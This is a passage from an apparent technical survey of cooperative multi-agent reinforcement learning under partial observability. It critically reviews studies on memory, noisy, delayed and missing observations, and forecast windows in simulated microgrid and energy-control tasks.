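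Phan and colleagues trained several algorithms 50 times each on a four-step version. The standard ones, which learn from the true state, all settled on opening the same door immediately, without listening, and scored −15. Their own method, AERIAL, replaces the true state in training with the agents' recurrent memories, combined by an attention layer that learns how the memories relate to one another. It averaged about 0. Without the attention layer, it usually learned to listen at every step, scoring −8. They cite an optimum of 4.8, but for the version they describe, in which opening a door ends the episode, the optimum is at least 5.06. Even AERIAL therefore fell well short of the optimum on a problem that exact solvers finish in seconds.

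### Which benchmarks need memory

Researchers have often treated recurrent agents' high scores as evidence that memory overcomes partial observability. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested this by training IPPO and MAPPO with and without a recurrent network on 37 scenarios. They tuned the settings for each scenario and trained every version ten times.

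They used six diagnostics. One is the difference in reward between policies with and without memory. The others estimate how well one thing predicts another:

- the current observation predicts the agent's action;
- the agent's history helps predict its action, beyond what its current observation already reveals;
- a teammate's private information helps predict the agent's action, beyond what the agent's own information already reveals;
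- the actions of two agents match within a step more than their observations explain;
- one agent's past predicts another's later actions.

The table counts the scenarios that met four of their criteria.

| Benchmark | Memory raises reward | Teammate's private information matters | Actions match within a step | Past of one agent predicts another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (particles moving in a plane) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
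| SMAX V1 (battles based on StarCraft) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (with more varied battles) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (agents move parts of one robot) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game with hidden hands) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooking in a shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (with hidden information) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
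| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory gave a statistically significant gain in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. In 14 of the other 21, the median difference favoured the policy without memory, and in two it was zero, so a ten-run test's potential to miss small gains does not explain most of these results. However, five of the 21 are Overcooked V1 layouts, where agents see everything and memory gives them no extra information. Without those five, the gain was significant in half of the 32 scenarios.

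All 37 scenarios passed the test for dependence on history, so the trained agents apparently store information that often doesn't increase their reward. But the test is lenient. Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions in time and required the real measurement to exceed the average shuffled one, which would happen by chance about half the time. A scenario also passes if any of the tested kinds of policy does.

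Overcooked V2 has hidden information by design, and teammates' private information matters in 9 of its 11 layouts, but memory helps in none. A recurrent agent's high score in such a task is not evidence that recurrence overcame partial observability, because an agent without memory does as well. Even when memory does improve scores, the recurrent network may only be counting steps. Earlier work that Tessera and colleagues cite found that fixed sequences of actions, which ignore observations, can win many maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC).

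Agents that train together can also succeed by following simple conventions. In the position paper *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue that recurrent agents often learn conventions that bypass both observations and memory. In their case study, these conventions failed when an agent had to work with partners that did not adapt to it.

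The 2026 results describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, and other algorithms might make better use of memory. This is most likely in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant gain there to the algorithms' failure to exploit recurrence.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

If a task needs the past, a designer must choose how much of it to supply. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Context Length Optimization with Low-Frequency Truncation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let a central network choose the window length during play. Their method uses a Fourier transform to split the recorded history into slow and fast fluctuations, then discards the fast ones. The central network takes the rest as input and picks a length from a set, which in the football tasks runs from 0 to 64 steps in powers of two. Its reward is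 a weighted sum of the agents' rewards.

In two simulated football tasks, the adaptive window outperformed fixed windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. The 64-step window was not the best fixed window in either task, but the paper is inconsistent about which one was. Its main comparison gives 16 steps for one task and 8 for the other, while its ablation section gives 32 and 16. Extra data can make a good policy harder to find, as happened in the search over windows for the Mars rovers.

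The gains over other ways of processing history are modest. On three battle maps, Duan and colleagues' method won 78.9, 52.7 and 77.9 per cent of battles. The best alternative, AMAGO, which uses a fixed-length window, won 76.1, 48.1 and 74.3 per cent. The gaps of 2.8 to 4.6 points are about the size of the reported margins of error. In a single episode of a soccer game on a grid, the adaptive team scored its first goal at step 41, and the teams using other methods scored theirs at steps 47, 56 and 59.

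Duan and colleagues report that the longest training run took about a month on one data-centre graphics processor. A less obvious drawback is that the central network reads every agent's history during play, so the agents no longer act on local information alone. To check whether this matters, Duan and colleagues also report results for a version that gives each agent only its own history. All nine win rates and their margins of error are identical to those of the centralised version. The two tables probably come from the same runs, so the benefit of sharing histories remains unknown.

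They also prove that an adaptive window loses less information than a fixed one in the long run. But the proof assumes that the adaptive choice converges to the best length while a fixed length keeps missing it, which is most of what needs to be proved.

### Noisy observations

In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. Observations contain no random error, and every battle starts in nearly the same way. Phan and colleagues built MessySMAC, which adds noise by flipping the sign of the measured values in an observation with a set probability, and varies the starts by making the agents take random steps before the battle officially begins.

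The added uncertainty changed the ranking of the algorithms. On one original map, MAPPO won 90 per cent of battles and AERIAL won 52 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance of flipped values and ten random steps, AERIAL did best on all six maps, including that one, and MAPPO made notable progress only there. As either kind of uncertainty increased, every method won less often, but AERIAL kept the highest average win rate. A variant that trained on the agents' raw joint history along with the true state did worst on every noisy map, so the gain came from the learned summaries.

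Flipped signs are an unusual kind of noise. A unit's health cannot be negative, so an agent might learn to recognise some corrupted readings, which it could not do with small random errors.

Tessera and colleagues tested policies without memory on two MPE tasks, adding Gaussian noise to the observations with a standard deviation of up to half that of each measurement. Performance fell further in the task where agents' actions depended more on their observations. Two tasks are weak evidence, but an agent that largely ignores its sensors should lose little when they fail. Robustness to noise can therefore be a sign that a policy follows a fixed convention.

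Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test, described in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. They trained each policy without disturbances and then exposed it to 13 kinds of disturbance. Six of these affected observations: random noise, a step-by-step worst-case attack and an attack by a trained adversary, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.

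Policies that scored higher without disturbances also tended to score higher under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. A policy that coped with altered actions could fail with altered observations, and one that coped with small errors in every agent's data could fail when a single agent had large errors. Testing an observation window against random sensor noise therefore shows little about what happens when one sensor breaks.

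Li and colleagues also compared recurrent networks with networks that have no memory and found that neither was generally better. Averaging over a longer history should reduce noise, as it does in Dec-Tiger, but it did not help consistently on these tasks.

### Late observations

Delayed observations are accurate but out of date. A single agent that sees the state d steps late can compute the probability of each possible current state from that old state and its own last d actions. A team member cannot do this exactly, because it does not know what its teammates have done during those steps.

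Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, delayed each agent's observations of other units but not of itself. They trained a predictor to estimate the current observation from delayed ones and the agent's past actions. The table shows the percentage of battles won on a SMAC map with five soldiers against six. Every row uses a recurrent actor.

| Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
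|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without delays | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With delays | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With delays, plus undelayed data during training | 58.1 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus the predictor | 81.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 44.7 |
| The same, plus a window of past observations | 73.4 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 39.8 | 23.4 |
| Full method | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 | 51.8 |

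The policy trained without delays won 84.8 per cent of its battles on current data and none on data two steps old. Training on delayed data did not help by itself. But when Fu and colleagues used undelayed data during training and gradually withdrew it from the actor, the team won 80.2 per cent at a two-step delay. The actors in the second and third rows have the same kind of network and the same inputs during play, so the delayed history must have contained enough information to win most battles, but ordinary training failed to find a policy that used it.

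Adding a window of past observations made the predictor worse on this map and on a harder one, but better on a third. On the third map, it raised the win rate at an eight-step delay from 24.7 to 60.9 per cent. The full method keeps the window and adds guidance from a policy trained with shorter delays. On the harder map, the full method's win rate fell from 94.1 per cent without delay to 57.6 per cent at a four-step delay and 6.2 per cent at eight steps.

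*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) tests a different method on another SMAC map. Without delay, the new method had a win rate of 89.06 per cent, against 84.38 per cent for TGCNet. The new method also had the highest average in all four delayed settings.

### Missing observations

Communication may also fail altogether for some steps. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study teams whose members receive each other's observations with some probability from 0 to 1, which they do not know in advance.

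The MARO method trains a recurrent network on all agents' observations to predict how each will change at the next step. During play, every agent runs its own copy and fills in missing observations with predictions. These add no new information, since they are computed from the agent's own data, but they give the actor the complete input it learned to use in training.

The table compares MARO with agents that use only their own observations, agents that replace missing data with zeros, and agents that also trained with gaps and flags marking them. The figures are average returns, and higher is better.

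| Task and algorithm | Own data only | Zeros for gaps | Trained with flagged gaps | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, each sees one coordinate (MAPPO) | −212.6 | −221.5 | −163.5 | −161.2 |
| Four agents, each sees one coordinate (MAPPO) | −1,116.9 | −1,196.5 | −1,149.7 | −827.4 |
| One agent sees the target, the other sees positions (MAPPO) | −70.5 | −82.2 | −30.9 | −31.4 |
| Foraging for food (QMIX) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

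Santos and colleagues found MARO as good as or better than every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations of task and algorithm. Both exceptions were in foraging, where the actors had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions and did badly when little data got through. Training them with simulated gaps raised the QMIX result from 0.44 to 0.60 but made some other combinations worse.

The favourable results are partly due to the choice of tasks. Santos and colleagues left out standard scenarios in which sharing observations gave no advantage even with perfect communication. They also let every agent see everything at the first step of each run. The predictor therefore always started with complete information, whereas a team that starts without contact would face a harder problem.

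### Average results and rare failures

Nearly all these results are averages, and a good average can hide rare but severe failures. The best three-step plan for Dec-Tiger scores 5.19 on average, but in 4.4 per cent of runs at least one agent opens the tiger's door. The average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is about −93, whereas a team that only listens always scores −6.

The published margins of error do not fill this gap. Santos and colleagues trained each version only three times, too few to give much indication of how bad an unlucky training run can be. The margins that Fu and colleagues report beside their win rates are about what chance would produce between batches of 32 battles, so they are little guide to how much the results would vary with retraining.

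Li and colleagues come closest to measuring bad cases. Their attacks deliberately choose damaging errors. To test changes in the environment, such as the mass of an object, the researchers draw 50 random variations and report the worst result. A failure that happens once in a hundred runs will still be absent from a set of 50 about 61 per cent of the time.

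## Simulated microgrids with windows of measurements and forecasts

Observation windows that contain both past measurements and forecasts are well suited to energy control. A battery operator must decide each hour whether to charge the battery, sell energy from it or hold energy in reserve, and forecasts of sunshine, demand and prices can help. Ren and colleagues apply such windows to several agents at once in their work on electricity trading between microgrids.

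### Four microgrids and an auction

Ren and colleagues simulate four microgrids with solar panels, batteries and demand to meet. Two usually have too little energy and two have too much. Each buys electricity a day ahead to cover 95 per cent of its forecast shortfall, then trades with its neighbours in an hourly auction. Every hour it chooses a price, a quantity to buy or sell, and a limit on how full its battery may be. A microgrid that is still short uses its battery, then buys emergency electricity from the main grid at 1.50 to 3.50 dollars per kWh. Microgrids with a surplus sell it to the main grid at 0.20 dollars per kWh.

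At hour t, microgrid i observes

oᵢ(t) = (c(t), Eᵢ(t), t, hᵢ(t))

Here c(t) is a market signal, Eᵢ(t) is the energy in the microgrid's own battery and t is the hour. Ren and colleagues call hᵢ(t) a "noisy temporal observation window". It holds the day-ahead purchase, forecast demand, forecast generation and the emergency price for every hour from t−1 to t+6, so the window has 32 numbers and the whole observation has 35.

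The market operator computes the market signal by subtracting the community's solar generation, day-ahead purchases and stored energy from its total demand. The signal is surplus if the result is below −30, deficit if it is above −20, and balanced otherwise. The auction also uses this signal to decide which buyers and sellers to match first.

Each microgrid learns with LSTM-MAPPO, a version of MAPPO that adds a recurrent encoder. Another component encodes the time of day as a sine wave, so the agent can learn daily cycles.

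Ren and colleagues took a year of records from four Australian households and averaged them into one 24-hour profile per household. Every simulated day repeats these profiles with Gaussian noise added, and the agents' observations contain further Gaussian noise. Ren and colleagues do not state the size of either noise.

They also simulate faults in the solar panels. In each hour, a sudden drop in output has a probability of 85 per cent, a gradual decline 10 per cent and a complete failure 1 per cent. If these are independent, as they write, some fault occurs in 87 per cent of hours. These rates are surprising, and the 85 per cent may be a misprint. They report no run without faults, so the effect of the faults on the results is unknown.

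### Where the gain came from

The table gives hourly averages for the whole community, with the same auction rule throughout.

| Algorithm | Reward (dollars) | Energy in storage (kWh) | Emergency purchases (kWh) | Sold to the main grid (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-MAPPO | −3.96 | 38.04 | 2.40 | 6.10 |
| MAPPO | −6.26 | 9.59 | 3.49 | 7.19 |
| IPPO | −6.54 | 3.22 | 3.63 | 7.66 |
| MADDPG-GCN | −7.52 | 1.02 | 4.06 | 7.97 |
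| MADDPG | −7.73 | 1.13 | 4.18 | 8.09 |
| MASAC | −7.81 | 0.10 | 4.22 | 8.26 |

MAPPO performed best among the algorithms without a recurrent encoder. Adding the encoder raised the hourly reward from −6.26 to −3.96 dollars and cut emergency purchases from 3.49 to 2.40 kWh.

Payments between microgrids cancel out, so the community's reward is its income from the main grid minus the cost of emergency electricity. The average emergency price, calculated from the table, was about 2.21 dollars for MAPPO's agents and 2.16 for the recurrent agents, so the recurrent agents gained very little by buying at cheaper hours. They bought 1.09 kWh less emergency electricity per hour and sold 1.09 kWh less to the main grid, because they kept energy that MAPPO's agents sold for 0.20 dollars and then had to replace at more than ten times that price.

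Keeping that energy does not require a forecast. The simulated batteries lose nothing and the export price never changes, so a microgrid that stores a spare kWh can, at worst, export it later for the same 0.20. If a shortage comes first, the stored kWh saves at least 1.50. Apart from limits on charging speed, it is always sensible to fill the battery before exporting. The weaker algorithms seem not to have learned this rule. MASAC's agents kept an average of 0.10 kWh in batteries that can hold 68, while the recurrent agents kept 38. The discount factor may have contributed, because at 0.95 per hour a dollar saved a day later counts for only 29 cents in training. Ren and colleagues did not test a fixed storage rule, so it is unclear how much of the 2.30-dollar gain it would have achieved.

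The choice of auction rule affected the reward nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. With recurrent agents, Ren and colleagues' new rule gave a reward of −3.98, while three older rules gave between −5.87 and −5.94. However, the microgrid with the largest demand did worse under the new rule, losing 3.43 dollars an hour compared with 2.93 under one of the older rules.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a companion study by the same group, with the same microgrids and window but prices ten times higher and no generation faults. It compares only recurrent algorithms, so it does not test the value of memory. It also compares three auction rules over 960 test days. Under the best one, a multi-round double auction, the microgrids bought 30.33 kWh of emergency electricity a day, compared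 with 34.00 and 34.37 under the others. The reported daily loss was 123.81 dollars, compared with 185.53 and 221.02. The 123.81 dollars cannot be a total for the community, because 30.33 kWh at 15 dollars or more per kWh costs at least 455 dollars, but it may be an average per microgrid. In the main study, the multi-round auction had no such advantage over the other older rules.

### What the window contributes

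In both studies, every agent sees one past hour and six future hours, with a single noise setting. Measuring how much the forecasts help would require training the same agents with shorter windows, including one with no forecasts. An agent that sees the full state would also be needed to measure how much partial observability reduces performance.

The comparison with MAPPO is also hard to interpret, because Ren and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether the recurrent encoder carries information from one window to the next. If it does, the agent can use data older than its window, so it does not follow a finite-window policy. If the encoder reads only the eight hours of each window, both agents have the same information and the recurrent one processes it better.

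Much of the information in the window may be redundant, because demand and generation follow the same profile every day and the agent observes the hour, so it can learn what usually comes next. Suppose actual demand is the profile value plus noise. If the forecast is the same profile value plus separate noise, an agent that knows the profile learns nothing from it. If the forecast is instead the actual demand plus noise of the same size, combining it with the profile halves the variance of the agent's error in predicting demand. Ren and colleagues do not say which kind of forecast they used. Real weather differs from day to day, so a real forecast would give the agent information that the hour does not.

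The eight day-ahead purchases in the window also add little, since they follow from the forecasts. If a microgrid expects demand of 20 kWh and generation of 4 kWh, it buys 0.95 × 16 = 15.2 kWh. The purchases are a second noisy copy of the same information, useful only for averaging out the noise.

The market signal, by contrast, gives each microgrid information it cannot measure itself, because it summarises everyone's demand, generation and storage. The operator broadcasts it, so it is common information in the sense of the coordinator theory. The agents' decisions also affect it. Using the averages in the table, the operator's calculation gives about −42 (surplus) for the recurrent agents and about −13 (deficit) for MAPPO's agents. The difference comes entirely from how much energy they keep in storage. Since the auction matches bids differently in surplus and deficit, the two groups probably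 traded under different rules much of the time.

Because each microgrid maximises its own profit, a high total reward does not mean that the policies form an equilibrium. A better test would be to retrain one microgrid while the other three keep their policies, and see whether it can earn more.

### The same controller with and without forecasts

Other researchers have studied the effect of forecasts separately, mostly with a single controller. In *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management*, Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) simulate a community of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, with solar panels, wind turbines, a battery and hydrogen storage. They trained three versions of a controller with PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends. The first received only current measurements, the second also received forecasts of demand 1, 6, 12,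 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, and the third received perfect forecasts.

| Information | Annual savings compared with having no battery (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Current measurements only | 2,439.86 |
| With real forecasts | 2,765.83 |
| With perfect forecasts | 3,054.94 |

The real forecasts captured 53 per cent of the possible gain, but the gain is only 33 cents per household per year. Purchases from the main grid fell by 0.29 per cent. One likely reason is that this community has little need for foresight, since its available solar and wind energy is about 3.5 times its demand and it imports only 1.4 per cent of the electricity it uses.

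The forecasts for 6 and 12 hours ahead were less accurate than always predicting average demand, and the 12-hour forecast tended to be high when demand was low (a correlation of −0.42). A learning controller could still use the 12-hour forecast by learning to reverse and rescale it. The adjusted forecast would explain about 18 per cent of the variation in demand, compared with 4 per cent for the 6-hour forecast. Atef and colleagues did not remove forecasts one at a time, so it is unknown which ones helped. They trained each version only once, and they describe the result as proof of concept.

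A low average error does not guarantee a useful forecast. *Diffusion-Based Forecasting for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control* (Zarifis, Kordonis and Maragos, 2025) compares several forecasting methods for planning battery trades in the New York electricity market. The controller looked three days ahead and replanned daily. Two neural networks had lower forecast errors than a simple autoregressive model, but trading on their forecasts earned 381 and 90 over ten test months, compared with 618 for the simple model. The networks sometimes predicted price peaks at slightly the wrong time, which reduces earnings because a battery makes its money at the peaks.

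A controller using their best forecasts, from a diffusion model, earned 858. One with perfect forecasts for the same three days earned 889, and one that knew all prices in advance earned 943. Looking only three days ahead therefore cost 5.7 per cent of the maximum, and forecast errors cost another 3.3 per cent. But in two of the ten months, the controller with imperfect forecasts beat the one with perfect forecasts. This can happen if a controller ignores what its stored energy will be worth after the forecast ends, a risk that Pla and colleagues also note for a wind-farm battery.

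Small improvements in accuracy can also appear to have large effects. Dimd, Völler and Midtgård (2026), in *The Impact of PV Generation Forecast and Multi-Objective Control Policy*, compared a neural network's solar forecasts with a persistence forecast. The network reduced the forecast error by 6 per cent, and the share of solar energy used locally rose from 78.1 to 84.5 per cent. They also report an 82 per cent fall in exports to the grid. If all the energy not used locally is exported, however, this rise implies a fall of only about 29 per cent, so the 82 per cent must measure something else. The battery also cycled more, which may shorten its life.

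### Longer forecasts and larger errors

ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, varied both the length and the accuracy of the forecasts. They simulate a local network that a storm has cut off from the main grid. One controller must restore power to critical users with local generators, batteries, solar panels and wind turbines. Its reward rises with the power it restores, weighted by priority, and falls if it cuts off users again or lets voltages leave the permitted range. The researchers trained separate agents for each combination, using a method that tries random changes to a policy and moves it towards those that work.

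| Forecast error | Agent, 1 hour ahead | Agent, 2 hours | Agent, 4 hours | Agent, 6 hours | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.53 | 18.94 | 19.98 |
| 5% | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.54 | 18.56 | 18.63 |
| 10% | 16.63 | 18.29 | 18.19 | 15.81 | 17.28 |
| 15% | 18.63 | 17.58 | 16.65 | 15.79 | 15.10 |
| 20% | 18.48 | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.19 | 14.57 |
| 25% | 16.70 | 16.64 | 16.27 | 14.07 | 12.86 |

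Model predictive control did best with perfect forecasts and worst with poor ones, because it plans as if the forecasts were correct. Among the learned agents, the one with a six-hour forecast lost the most reward as errors grew. A longer forecast cannot lower the best achievable reward, so this agent's lower reward came from a failure to learn. Small differences in the table mean little, because the one-hour agent's reward fell by two points between 5 and 10 per cent error and recovered at 15 per cent.

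The effect of forecast errors also depends on whether the controller can correct a bad decision. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) reports a test that added random errors of up to 30 per cent to forecasts of solar output and demand. The controller's average regret, its extra cost compared with a benchmark controller, rose by only 3.75 per cent. By comparison, training the policy for longer had reduced regret by 36 per cent. The controller sees the battery's true charge at every step and replans, so errors that average to zero partly cancel out. Real errors may not cancel so easily, since a forecast can miss cloud that lasts all afternoon.

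A steel plant has less room to correct errors because it works in batches. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (2026) describes a simulated plant that schedules production around forecasts of prices and renewable energy. The plant always met its daily quota with forecast errors of up to 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, the controller could no longer identify the cheap periods reliably and delayed production, so on a few days the plant finished only about 50 batches and missed the quota. The design did not force it to catch up before the end of the day. Longer forecasts reduced the cost per batch.

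In a wind-farm simulation, Lu and colleagues increased the forecast horizon K from one step to four. Costs fell each time, and the first step brought the largest improvement. Forecasts with relative errors of 30 per cent still gave better results than no forecasts.

### Several controllers with forecasts

*Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents in a simulated steel plant. One schedules production every 5 minutes, another runs hydrogen storage every 15 minutes and the third runs a battery every minute. All three receive three-hour forecasts of renewable generation and prices, with a fixed accuracy of 90 per cent. They decide in a fixed order, so the hydrogen agent sees the production decision before acting and the battery agent sees both earlier decisions.

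The plant had no production failures. The time it spent above its contracted power limit fell from 4.56 to 0.06 hours a day, and electricity costs fell by 91 per cent compared with the original operation. But a simple rule-based controller with the same storage reduced costs by about 79 per cent. Model predictive control with the same forecasts cost less than the agents, but it changed the plant's power faster than allowed 167 times a day, compared with 30 times for the agents.

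When Paizulamu and colleagues let the agents act in parallel without seeing each other's decisions, production learning hardly changed, but the rewards of the two storage agents fluctuated more. This comparison tests the value of information about partners, which weather and price forecasts don't provide.

*EnergyTwin* (2025), a multi-agent microgrid simulator, measures how often the battery is below 5 per cent of capacity while the solar panels produce nothing. In such an hour, losing the main grid would immediately force the microgrid to cut demand. The share of such hours fell from 48.81 to 11.90 per cent with forecasts and repeated replanning. The baseline had neither, so the result does not separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the planning method. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of university cooling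 equipment, has the same limitation. It reports energy use of 66.49 MWh for a learned controller that plans ahead with demand forecasts and 74.35 MWh for one that uses only the latest power reading and chooses one step at a time.

Communication is a more serious problem after a disaster. In *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use decentralised control because a storm may damage the communication network. They model mobile generators, mobile batteries and repair crews as agents in a Dec-POMDP. The agents aim to restore as much power as possible, but each sees only local conditions, such as nearby damage, demand and traffic. After the agents choose their actions, however, a central controller adjusts the generators and switches, so the simulated network still depends on some communication.

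Similar observations appear outside energy. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) studies centres that send perishable stock to one another, with deliveries taking one to four days. Each centre sees the age of its own stock, the goods on their way to it and its unmet demand from the previous day. It also sees how much of their demand all the centres met that day. This last observation is common information, like the microgrids' market signal, but it arrives a day late. The agents use recurrent policies because the current observation does not fully describe how the system is developing.

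### What counts as a failure

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the main grid always supplies emergency electricity, so no customer loses power. Emergency purchases measure cost and dependence on the grid, but not how the microgrids would cope with an outage. The simulation also leaves out power line limits. Atef and colleagues decline to claim that forecasts make their community more resilient, because that would require figures such as unserved energy and the longest outage the community could survive.

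ul Abdeen and colleagues do measure outages. They use SAIDI, a standard index of the average time customers spend without power, and report that their full method reduced it by 27 per cent compared with model predictive control across 15 test scenarios. However, their comparison of forecast lengths and errors reports only the controller's reward, so it is unclear how much longer customers would be without power if the forecasts were poor.

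CityLearn, a simulator in which one agent controls many buildings or each building has its own agent, could support a more direct test. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (2024) describes simulated power cuts during which buildings must rely on their own resources, and any demand they cannot meet counts as unserved energy. *CityLearn v2* (2024) also defines a measure of the share of outage time in which an occupied building is too far from its target temperature. Researchers could vary the observation window and compare both measures.

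These results come from simulations, though several use recorded weather, demand or prices. The campus cooling study comes closest to a deployed system because one of its three controllers is the rule-based one that the university uses, which consumed 92.35 MWh. The study evaluated all three over a two-month period. The equipment can run under only one controller at a time, so at least two of the three totals must come from a model unless the researchers tested the controllers at different times.
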